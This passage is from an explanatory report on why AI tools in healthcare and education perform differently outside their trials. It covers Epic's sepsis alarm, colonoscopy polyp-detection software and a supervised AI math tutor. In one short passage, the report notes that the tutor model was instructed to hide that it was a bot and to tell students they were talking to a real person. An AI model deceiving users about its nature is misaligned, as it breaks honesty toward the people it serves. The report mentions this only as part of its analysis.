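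Recording habits also cause differences between hospitals, because the model can use only what staff have entered. In a patient's first hour, the second version gives unreliable scores until the laboratory returns a complete blood count, a routine blood test. Some hospitals draw and process this test faster than others. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a result. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. The AUCs in the table leave them out, and so overstate how much the alarm helped septic patients as a whole, especially at Michigan.

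### Inputs that reveal what doctors suspect

A model can also appear to predict sepsis by picking up signs that a doctor has already recognized it. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order enters the record and the patient's score rises. If the patient later meets the formal criteria for sepsis, the model gets credit for predicting it, even though the doctor already suspected it. Researchers call this label leakage because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

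Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for it using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time, then moved the cutoff earlier in steps. The earliest cutoff excluded every score after a clinician first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they treated as the first sign that treatment was being planned.

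| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

So the same model looks good, poor or useless on the same patients, depending on which scores the researchers include. The strictest cutoff matters most to a hospital, because an alarm can speed up treatment only if it sounds before treatment starts. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of the four orders came before the patient met the criteria.

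Part of the drop occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay, which would make any model do worse. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no data on doctors' orders. When they moved the cutoff from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of treatment, the comparison model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger fall suggests that Epic's model depended on doctors' suspicions, though the sparse early records account for much of the decline.

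Such inputs make a model's accuracy depend on local medical habits. An order for blood cultures is an excellent predictor of sepsis at a hospital where doctors order them only when they strongly suspect it, but a much weaker one where doctors order them for almost every fever. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, call these inputs "operational" because they reflect how a hospital delivers care as well as the patient's biology. They argue that nobody can guarantee that a model with operational inputs will work elsewhere. They would want an explanation if a model that predicts readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

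### When sepsis is rarer

An alarm with the same sensitivity and specificity is less often correct where an illness is rarer, as in the earlier example of 1,000 screened patients. The general formula, in which prevalence is the share of patients who have the illness, is:

correct alarms as a share of all alarms = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

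At OHSU, the second version had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88%, and 6.4% of the patients left after the exclusions had sepsis. The sepsis rate was 1.8% at MetroHealth and 0.9% at the two small rural hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study. The table applies OHSU's sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 patients at each of these three rates.

| Prevalence | Sepsis cases | True alarms | False alarms | Correct alarms |
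|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | 640 | 384 | 1,123 | 25% |
| 1.8% | 180 | 108 | 1,178 | 8% |
| 0.9% | 90 | 54 | 1,189 | 4% |

Staff at the rural hospitals would get 22 false alarms for each true one, compared with 3 at OHSU. They would have good reason to start ignoring the alarm, and a pilot at OHSU would not have revealed this problem.

In reality, 20% of alarms at MetroHealth were correct, because specificity there was 96% instead of 88%. Its patients without sepsis were probably less sick and easier to rule out. An easier mix of patients lowers the share of false alarms, which can offset the increase caused by low prevalence. A hospital can't know which effect will be larger until it looks at its own data.

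### Reports of fewer deaths

Some hospitals have reported better survival after introducing a sepsis alarm. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study of Epic's first version, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% once an alert was in use. They consider the study prone to bias. It used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis, and staff paying more attention to sepsis may record milder cases. Adding patients who were likely to survive anyway lowers the death rate even if care does not improve.

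The best-known rival to Epic's model is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). In 2022, Adams, Henry and colleagues published a prospective study of patient outcomes at several hospitals after TREWS was introduced. That August, Halamka and Cerrato wrote in *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* that two recent studies suggested sepsis algorithms might be ready for routine use. TREWS is a reason not to judge all sepsis alarms by Epic's first version, and Wong and colleagues note that its reported accuracy is generally higher than that of Epic's second version. But following patients after an alarm goes live is a weak way to measure its effect on deaths, because clinicians who respond quickly to an alarm may also be less busy or more skilled, and their patients might have done better even without the alarm.

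A randomized trial can separate the effect of an alarm from the effect of the people who respond to it. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial of a related product, a cardiac arrest alarm made by the Korean company VUNO, which employs some of the researchers. Four hospitals in South Korea began with usual care and switched to the alarm one after another in random order, so each hospital's results with the alarm can be compared with its own results before the switch. About 72,700 patients were due to take part, and the team expects its main results in 2027.

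The trial may show whether the alarm prevents cardiac arrests in those hospitals. It will provide less evidence about other kinds of hospital, because the organizers chose four academic centers of about 850 beds each to keep differences between them small. They also set a separate alarm threshold for each hospital. Kim and colleagues mention another commercial AI device, made by Pacmed, that had regulatory clearance in Europe but performed so badly at an independent site that it needed retraining there.

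### Training the model on local patients

Epic's second version partly addresses the problem of transfer. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and the second had higher AUCs at all four health systems (0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84). It also seems to depend less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When the team counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUCs fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

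Dutta and colleagues likewise report no significant loss of accuracy before treatment. For Sepsis-3, however, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from local training, because Epic also replaced the first version's simple statistical formula with a more flexible type of model and changed how it was trained. All four health systems had retrained the model before using it, so Wong and colleagues could not say how it performs without that step. Even after local training, there were large differences between the health systems, and at least 74% of alarms were still false in every system at the score threshold that catches 60% of cases.

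In August 2025, Epic told the researchers that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organizations still used the first.

### What local testing costs a small hospital

Youssef and colleagues would reply that a hospital model doesn't need to work everywhere if each hospital tests it locally, before and during use, and adjusts it to its own patients. On this view, a good result elsewhere is only a reason to start testing. The nine-hospital results strongly support this, since knowing which network a hospital belonged to helped little in predicting how the alarm would perform there.

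Testing is difficult for a small hospital because it has few sepsis cases. Mass General Brigham trained its version on about 250,000 encounters from five months of 2023. Its hospital network includes two critical access hospitals, a US category for small, mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 11,215 encounters during the five and a half months of Dutta and colleagues' study, and 102 of these involved sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition. Each hospital therefore had an average of 51 sepsis cases in that time, and at the average rate of encounters, one hospital would need about 20 years to collect 250,000.

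Youssef and colleagues point out that even a small amount of local data can help a hospital adjust an existing model, but testing the result also takes cases. If the alarm caught 60% of 51 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 47% to 73%. The hospital would need about 370 cases, or more than three years of silent running, to narrow that interval to five percentage points either way. Repeated half-yearly checks would be just as imprecise. If sensitivity fell from 60% to 45% between one half-year and the next, the hospital could not tell the change from chance.

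The alarm can also distort the later checks. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a clinician orders a culture and gives antibiotics. A false alarm may prompt a doctor to do both, and may then be counted as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, but they found it somewhat reassuring that sepsis rates did not change after the second version went live. A silent run avoids the distortion, but the four health systems already relied on a sepsis alarm for patient care, so they could not turn it off to test two versions silently.

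Testing takes skilled staff as well. An editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study urged health systems to employ data scientists who can evaluate such models. It also warned that hospitals might be unable to validate more complex models locally, which would leave developers responsible for publishing how and where they had tested them.

Small hospitals can share the work by joining a larger group. The model that Mass General Brigham trained on all its hospitals had an AUC of 0.89 at the two critical access hospitals, the same as in the system overall. An independent rural hospital could pool its data with similar hospitals if they all agree on a definition of sepsis and record the model's inputs the same way.

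## Polyp detection: trial gains that shrank in routine care

The sepsis results differed between hospitals, which is a reason to test a system in many places. But even many tests can mislead if they all share an unusual condition. AI that helps doctors find bowel polyps did well in dozens of randomized trials, yet some clinics saw little or no benefit when they later used it in routine care.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large intestine and inspects the lining while drawing the tube back out. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and can usually remove them on the spot. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of examinations that find at least one. A doctor with a low ADR is probably missing adenomas, some of which will become cancers. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma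 Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that each additional percentage point of ADR is associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer between examinations.

Computer-aided detection software analyzes the camera's video live, draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and often plays a sound. The doctor then decides whether the marked spot is a polyp and whether to remove it. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so it can't detect an adenoma behind a fold the doctor never opened up.

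### The pooled trials

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes a pooled analysis of 44 randomized trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. An earlier pooled analysis of 21 trials found similar rates, 44.0% and 35.9%. In some trials, each patient had two examinations in a row, so the second could reveal what the first missed. According to *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, AI cut the share of adenomas missed in these trials from 35.3% to 16.1%.

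If every extra point of ADR lowered cancer risk by 3%, eight points would prevent about 22% of the cancers that appear between examinations (1 − 0.97^8). The real benefit is probably smaller, because most of the additional adenomas are tiny. The share of patients with an advanced growth, meaning a cancer or one of the adenomas most likely to become cancer, rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. The American Gastroenterological Association reviewed this evidence in 2025 and recommended neither for nor against the software, because its effect on cancer cases and deaths was so uncertain. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, describes the guidance as still neutral.

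The estimated gain had also shrunk as trials accumulated. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Colonoscopy* lists a 2021 pooled analysis of five trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR) by a relative 44%. In the pooled analysis of 44 trials, the relative increase was 21%.

### Three months at Stanford

In *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023) tested GI Genius, the first such device approved in the United States, as a clinic might try out any new equipment. Stanford installed it in its largest outpatient endoscopy unit from February to May 2022. The endoscopists received the manufacturer's standard training and could switch the software off. They did not know the researchers' hypotheses, and they used the device in 97% of eligible examinations.

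The adenoma detection rate was 41.8% in 619 screening and follow-up examinations by 24 endoscopists just before the unit introduced AI, and 40.1% in the same number of examinations by the same doctors with it. To account for anything that affected all units at once, the team compared this change with the change over the same period at five Stanford units without the device. After this comparison and an adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 1.14 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.56). Zhou, who practices at Stanford, writes that the unit did not keep the system.

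The Stanford study did not find a benefit from the device, but it was too small to rule out the gain reported in the trials. The trials' average relative gain of 21% would have raised Stanford's ADR from 41.8% to about 51%. That is an odds ratio of about 1.43, which lies inside the study's confidence interval.

A pooled analysis of eight non-randomized studies of routine use, with 9,782 patients, also found no clear gain. ADR was 44% with AI and 38% without, but the interval around the 11% relative gain ran from a 3% loss to a 28% gain. Some routine-use studies found a clear improvement. In *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection*, three doctors at a rural US center raised their combined ADR from 30.1% to 35.8% after they began using the software. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*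 also reports a gain, and notes that two pooled analyses of real-world studies disagree on whether there is one.

### Randomized trials closer to ordinary practice

Randomized trials in ordinary clinics are more informative, because patients are assigned to AI at random. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* describes a trial at seven university and non-university hospitals, and *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* describes one at five outpatient practices. Two other recent trials took place where detection was already high. Hsu and colleagues ran one at four hospitals in Taiwan, and a conference abstract in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* reports the other.

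| Setting | Patients | ADR with AI | ADR without AI | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven hospitals in Europe and Canada | 497 | 38.4% | 37.7% | 0.7 (−7.8 to 9.2) |
| Five private practices | 914 | 34.5% | 32.9% | 1.6 (−4.5 to 7.7) |
| Screening, with high detection rates | 1,373 | 54.7% | 53.9% | 0.8 (−4.5 to 6.1) |
| Four hospitals in Taiwan | 1,356 | 58.5% | 53.3% | 5.2 (−0.1 to 10.5) |

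None of the four trials found a statistically significant gain. Their average gain, weighted by trial size, was 2.4 points, with an interval from about −0.6 to 5.4, which excludes the 8-point gain in the larger pool. But these four are not a complete list, and the results across all trials remain favorable. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a 2026 analysis of 48 trials, still found relative gains of 15% to 26% for three leading products. The software may also help detect sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that don't count toward the ADR but can also lead to cancer. Two of the four trials found more of these with AI, though the Taiwanese trial did not.

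### Competing explanations for the gap

Poor study design may explain some of the disappointing results from routine use, because a before-and-after comparison can hide a real gain if the later patients happen to have fewer adenomas. But the four trials in the table assigned patients at random, so this problem can't explain their results. High detection rates without AI can't explain all of them either. Without AI, doctors in the seven hospitals and the private practices found adenomas about as often as doctors in the 44 pooled trials, so they had as much room to improve.

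Another possibility is that doctors in the early trials tried harder when the AI was on. They could see the boxes, so they could not be blinded to which examinations used the software. Extra effort in the AI group alone would look like a benefit of the software, whereas equal extra effort in both groups would cancel out. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, point out that the doctors in the trials were often experienced endoscopists who had also co-written the published papers. Such doctors may have exposed the lining more thoroughly when demonstrating the device.

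Examinations in the AI groups took about half a minute longer on average, according to an abstract of the 44-trial analysis published by France's Institut national du cancer. Doctors spent some of that time removing additional growths, including almost two harmless ones for every ten examinations, so the extra time isn't clear evidence of greater care. Doctors in the later trials could also see the AI's boxes, but their detection improved little. Knowing about the AI is therefore not enough to produce a large gain, though hoping that it works might be. Researchers could test this by measuring how much of the lining doctors expose with and without the software.

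Unusual skill among the trial doctors is a poor explanation for the larger gains in trials. The software seems to help less skilled doctors more, so if the early trials relied on experts, the gain should have been smaller than in routine care. In Taiwan, the ADR of doctors who had done fewer than 2,000 examinations rose from 47.9% to 58.0% with AI, while more experienced doctors had no significant gain. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in Norway in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Stanford's results don't fit this pattern neatly, because the doctors there with the lowest detection rates did not clearly benefit.

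Doctors in ordinary work may also ignore the alarms. Rex's *Another real world U.S. trial of computer aided detection fails to impress* discusses a US survey in which 82% complained of too many false positives. At Stanford, 12 endoscopists turned the sound off, and 7 of the 21 who answered a later survey thought colleagues might have ignored the boxes because they appeared so often. Beforehand, 86% had been enthusiastic about AI, so lack of interest was not the cause there. Before they learned the results, 43% believed the device had improved their performance, so a pilot that relied on users' impressions would have looked much more successful.

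*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* offers the most direct evidence about ignored alarms. In 1,700 examinations at a Montreal hospital, the ADR with AI was 49.9% in a doctor's first three procedures of the day and 39.9% in later ones. Without AI, it stayed at about 40% all day. The drop is consistent with doctors tiring of the alarms, but patients weren't randomly assigned to time slots, so later patients may have been healthier or harder to examine. Reviewers could settle the question by using the videos to count how many correctly marked adenomas doctors dismissed.

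Weak study designs don't fully explain why the gains shrank in routine care, and exceptional skill is an unlikely explanation. The evidence can't separate the effect of extra effort in the early trials from that of inattention in routine care, because no study has varied one while holding the other fixed.

### Detection without AI in four Polish centers

The software might also change how well doctors work when it is off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, using data from four Polish centers that joined a large trial in late 2021. From then on, the AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The team compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods, and each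 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The adenoma detection rate (ADR) without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI's boxes and paid less attention without them. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI.

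The main objection is that no center in the study went without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the lining, which Zhou considers an important gap. Detection also fell most at the two centers where it had been highest, as one would expect if their first period had been unusually good by chance.

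In the second period, doctors using the software had an ADR of 25.3%, also below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had it. The doctors may have grown less careful in all their work, or the patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would be unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons other than AI. But the same argument makes it doubtful that AI could erode those skills so quickly. A lapse in attention on days without AI seems more plausible than a lasting loss of skill.

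The Norwegian study supports this reading. Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
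| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the results for the experienced doctors are still compatible with a fall to about 23%, and the measure leaves out the smallest polyps. The Polish doctors were also switching between work with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors no longer used it, so both results would fit a loss of attention that fades once the AI is gone. In a reply to letters about the Polish study, three of its researchers called it "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

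A short pilot would normally miss this kind of harm because it measures detection while the AI is on. The harm would appear when the system is down, or when a doctor also works at a clinic that doesn't have it. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend tracking each team's performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with it off. A clinic needs about 820 examinations without AI before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each Polish center did about 200 in the first three months, so one center would need about a year for each period.

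### What repeated trials can share

The 44 trials look like strong evidence because so many teams got similar results. Their number protects well against chance. Suppose that each trial's result is the sum of three parts:

result = e + b + random error

A trial measures the gain from AI in ordinary practice plus whatever the trial conditions add, such as doctors taking special care when the AI is on. Averaging 44 trials of equal size makes the random error about 6.6 times smaller (the square root of 44), but if trial conditions add the same amount every time, the average still includes all of it. If AI adds 3 points in ordinary practice and trial conditions add another 5, the pooled estimate will settle near 8 as researchers add trials, and its confidence interval will narrow around that number even though the gain in ordinary practice is 3.

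Nobody knows how large b is here, and conditions were not identical across the trials. But a clinic deciding whether to buy the software would learn more from one large trial with ordinary doctors doing routine work than from several more trials led by enthusiasts.

Even trials in ordinary clinics may share a different distortion. When the same doctors work both with and without AI, as they did in Taiwan, their examinations without AI may be worse than if it had never been introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could have exaggerated the gains in earlier trials. In their own data, detection with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than detection without it over the same period, but 3.1 points lower than detection before AI was introduced.

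Hsu and colleagues checked for this kind of drift and found none. The ADR without AI was 52.9% in the first half of their trial and 53.7% in the second. A gradual decline is therefore unlikely, but this comparison would not reveal a drop in the first few weeks. A trial could avoid the problem by randomizing whole clinics, so that doctors in the comparison group never use the software.

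## AI tutors: one good classroom trial and the record of repetition

AI tutors have been tested in far fewer randomized trials than polyp detection, which has dozens, so a school may have to decide whether to use one based on a single good trial. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM Team, from Google and the British math platform Eedi, describes such a trial. It ran for seven weeks in five UK secondary schools, with 165 students aged 13 to 15.

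On Eedi, students answer multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option corresponds to a known misunderstanding. When a student gets the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offers help. This was a written hint for 91 of the students and a text chat for the other 74. The platform randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor working alone or to LearnLM, a Google language model trained for teaching. A tutor read each message LearnLM drafted, then approved, edited or replaced it before anything was sent to the student.

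The tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. Students answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time after a chat with the supervised AI, compared with 60.7% after a chat with a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. The trial is good evidence that supervised AI beats hints. The 95% interval for its 5.5-point lead over human tutors runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so the evidence that it beats them is weak.

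The tutors found no harmful or risky content in the drafts. They found factual errors in five, about 0.1% of the total. In one of the five, the model put Chinese characters into an English message. Google cited the 0.1% figure in *Our latest commitments in AI and learning* as a sign that LearnLM is reliable.

### Counting messages, students or schools

No harmful drafts were found, but the upper bound this puts on the rate of harm varies greatly depending on what one counts. The table uses the exact bound because the rule of three is inaccurate for a sample as small as five.

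| Unit | Number in the trial | 95% upper bound on the share with a harmful draft |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted messages | 3,617 | 0.08% |
| AI chats in the main analysis | 467 | 0.6% |
| All students in the trial | 165 | 1.8% |
| Students assigned to tutoring | 74 | 4.0% |
| Schools | 5 | 45% |

The 1.8% figure is too low because it counts the 91 students who got hints, whose results aren't evidence about the AI. The calculation should include at most about 74 students. The team doesn't report how many of these students had a chat that used the AI, but they averaged 13 chats each and about half of all chats used it, so nearly all of them probably did.

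The bound for schools is so high because, even if 45% of schools would see a harmful draft within seven weeks, a group of five would see none about one time in twenty.

Whether to count messages or students depends on what would cause the failure. If the model occasionally produces an offensive sentence at random, whoever is typing, each message is a separate chance of failure, and 3,617 messages is a fair count. But some failures depend on the student. A tutor might respond badly when a teenager mentions self-harm, and a trial with 74 students may not include anyone who does. Thousands of messages about fractions would not test how the tutor responds to self-harm.

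Other failures, such as a weak process for passing worrying messages to staff, depend on the school. The five schools varied widely in exam results and family income, but in all of them only 2% to 11% of students spoke English as an additional language, less than the national average. A big-city school where half the students do would be a new kind of site. If the model handles these students' messages badly, many will be affected at once.

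The title of the trial report makes a claim about students, so the 4% bound is the relevant one for schools like these five. A head teacher elsewhere also needs to know how much schools differ, and five schools provide little evidence about that. The trial would have needed 299 students using the AI to support a claim that fewer than 1 student in 100 would receive a harmful draft over seven weeks, and 29 schools to support a claim that fewer than 1 school in 10 would have a serious failure.

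People can easily confuse messages with conversations. Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, a newsletter based on an interview with one of the trial's leaders, reported zero safeguarding issues in "over 3,000 conversations", but the trial had over 3,000 messages. With 3,000 conversations, the upper bound would be 0.1% per conversation, about a sixth of the bound that the 467 chats in the analysis support.

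Even the lowest bound in the table allows for many harmful drafts at scale. Each student in the tutoring group accounted for about seven AI drafts a week. At that pace, a school with 1,000 students would generate about 265,000 drafts in a 38-week year, and a rate of 0.08% would mean about 220 harmful drafts.

### What the supervising tutors changed

The LearnLM Team examined the AI's uncorrected drafts, so its record is better evidence about the AI alone than the absence of incidents in Utah, where physicians could stop a bad renewal before it reached anyone. Still, the check was less thorough than the total of 3,617 drafts suggests. After the trial, tutors went back over the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten. Each of the other 2,691 had only one reader, the tutor who approved it during a lesson, possibly with other chats open. The count omits any factual error or harmful remark that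 tutor missed.

Tutors also steered the conversations that the drafts came from, changing an average of two drafts per chat. Each change affected the student's next message and therefore what the AI had to answer. Pacing was the most common reason for an edit, at 44.3%. LearnLM kept asking questions after students had understood the point, and tutors reported that some students grew frustrated and lost interest. A review for harmful content would not record students giving up on math, which might have happened more often without a tutor.

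Students in the trial may also have behaved better than they would with an ordinary chatbot. They knew that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same in both kinds of chat. The model's instructions told it not to reveal that it was a bot, and one sample reply reminded rude students that they were talking to a real person. Teenagers who know that no person is reading their messages may try much harder to provoke the model.

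Schools have a financial reason to drop the human supervisor. From a small simulation after the trial, the LearnLM Team estimated that a supervised AI chat costs £0.861, compared with £0.997 for a chat with a tutor alone. Less than half a penny of the £0.861 goes to the AI, and the rest is the tutor's pay. A school therefore saves about 14% if it keeps the supervisor and almost the whole cost if it doesn't. Eedi already plans to let the AI run by itself and alert a moderator when a conversation goes off track. The supervisor's contribution could be large, since Langreo (2026) reports in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* that human involvement appears to be a key factor in whether AI-assisted tutoring works.

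### Classroom software that researchers tested again

Tutors based on large language models are too new to have had many repeated trials, so the best record comes from older classroom software, which has been tested repeatedly for decades. Those trials measured learning, not safety, but they show how much a result can depend on teachers and schools, and many harms would depend on them too.

In the 2000s, the US Congress ordered a large test of reading and math software. SRI's *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* describes how the Department of Education chose 16 products with the help of expert panels and tested them with 439 teachers in 132 schools. According to MERLOT, a catalog of teaching materials, the 2007 report found no significant gain in test scores for any of its four groups of products, though effects varied substantially between schools.

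Teachers' inexperience with the software does not seem to explain the poor results. Mathematica's *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* reports that only one of the 10 products followed for a second year had a significant positive effect. Teachers' experience with the software made no systematic difference. Education Week (2009) reported that two algebra products raised scores among students whose teachers had used the same product for two consecutive years, but with so many products and subgroups, that could have been luck.

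Cognitive Tutor Algebra I guides students through problems and is meant to move them on once they have mastered a skill. An early version did well in three Pittsburgh high schools in 1993–94. The *2023 ESSA Math Research Report* (2023) from Carnegie Learning, which sells the course, describes a later randomized trial of the full course, textbook included, that the research organization RAND ran in 147 schools in seven states. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, reports no significant difference in the first year. In the second, students in high schools with the software scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher than those without it, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 58th percentile. The difference in middle schools was similar but not statistically significant.

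Sales and Pane (2018) used the software's logs to check whether the gain was larger in the second year because teachers had learned to use the software as its designers intended. Students often moved on without showing mastery and took units out of order, and they did both more often in the second year, which counts against that explanation. Perhaps teachers had learned when to overrule the software, or had become better at teaching the rest of the course, but we can't tell which from the logs. A one-year pilot would have missed the benefit, while a pilot with experienced teachers would have led new schools to expect too much in their first year.

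Eedi's own platform has a similar history. In a trial with 3,448 students at 20 schools, Eedi reports no clear difference from other schools after six months, then gains of 0.17 standard deviations after twelve months, 0.46 after eighteen and about 0.3 after two years. A second trial found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Eedi attributes the difference between the trials to how teachers used the platform. In the first, teachers built lessons around the questions students had got wrong. In the second, only 33% of teachers used the platform in class. That explanation is plausible, but Eedi compared the two trials after seeing the results, and schools where teachers use a product eagerly may differ in other ways. Testing the explanation would require randomizing the classroom support.

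Some repetitions have succeeded. ASSISTments is a homework tool that gives students immediate feedback and shows teachers where the class went wrong. Roschelle, Feng and colleagues tested it in a randomized trial with 2,850 seventh-graders in Maine, described in *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement*. Students who used it scored significantly higher on an end-of-year standardized test. According to WestEd's *Efficacy of ASSISTments Online Homework Support for Middle School Mathematics Learning*, people accepted the result but wondered whether it would hold outside Maine and whether it would last.

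WestEd, a research organization, and its partners ran a second trial of ASSISTments in 63 North Carolina schools. Conditions were worse than in Maine because COVID-19 closures interrupted the year in which the researchers measured the effect. Even so, students from the schools with ASSISTments did better on state math tests a year after they had stopped using it. Arnold Ventures' *A Replication Randomized Controlled Trial (RCT) of ASSISTments* puts the gain at about 31% of what eighth-graders normally learn in a year.

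The design of the second trial probably helped. Overdeck Family Foundation's *Long-Term Effects of an Online Math Tool on U.S. Adolescents’ Achievement* notes that teachers had a warm-up year with the tool before the study year, as well as training and coaching. A school that buys ASSISTments without this preparation and support can't count on the same gain. The tool's role is also limited. Teachers still assign homework and run lessons as before, so a new school has less to get wrong.

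That record may not carry over when a company adds a chatbot to a proven product. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) cites an observation by EdReports, which reviews teaching materials, that evidence for an established product rarely transfers to its new AI features.

### Better practice, worse exams

A trial can also measure the wrong outcome. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied high school math students in Turkey, some of whom could use GPT-4 while they practiced. According to *Launched*, Eedi's announcement of its next trial, students with an unrestricted version of the tutor did better while they had it, but on later tests without it they did significantly worse than students who had never had AI.

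The two results are compatible because they measure different things:

practice score = what the student can do alone + what the tool contributes

exam score = what the student can do alone

Suppose students who practice without AI score 50 points in both practice and the exam. If a chatbot adds 20 points to practice scores, but students who rely on it learn 5 points less, they will score 65 in practice and 45 in the exam. A pilot that recorded only practice scores would show a gain of 15 points. Adding more students or schools would make that figure more precise but would not reveal the 5-point loss in the exam.

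This isn't direct evidence against LearnLM, whose instructions forbade it to give students the answer. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a March 2026 Stanford review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, found that tools with such restrictions show more promise than general chatbots. The Eedi trial also had a better measure than practice scores. Students answered the first question of the next unit before getting any help with it, so it worked as a small unaided test. But they answered it on the same day, so they may have remembered an explanation briefly without learning it.

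The design would also have hidden any harm that builds up slowly. Because the same students switched between AI and human tutors from one chat to the next, a student who was gradually losing the habit of working alone would have done worse after both kinds of chat, and the comparison between them would barely have changed. The LearnLM Team acknowledges that its trial could not isolate cumulative effects and recommends keeping each student with one kind of help for several months. Comparing tutored students with those who got only hints would be a partial check, but over seven weeks it would detect only a fairly quick decline.

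### The evidence in 2026

The November update of Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 studies that can show cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Five of the new studies examined tools for students in US schools, and the March review had found no studies of this kind. The reviewers caution against assuming the findings hold for US schools in general.

The results so far are modest. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the review found some uses of AI more promising than others, but almost all came with caveats. *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know* (Meltzer, 2026) summarizes the November review as finding that most AI tools don't help students learn, and that tools made for education are not necessarily better than general chatbots. More important for safety, Fesler and colleagues reported in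 March that causal studies had left the effects on students' social and emotional development largely unexamined. Even if math scores are good, a school has very little evidence about whether an AI tutor makes teenagers lonelier or more anxious.

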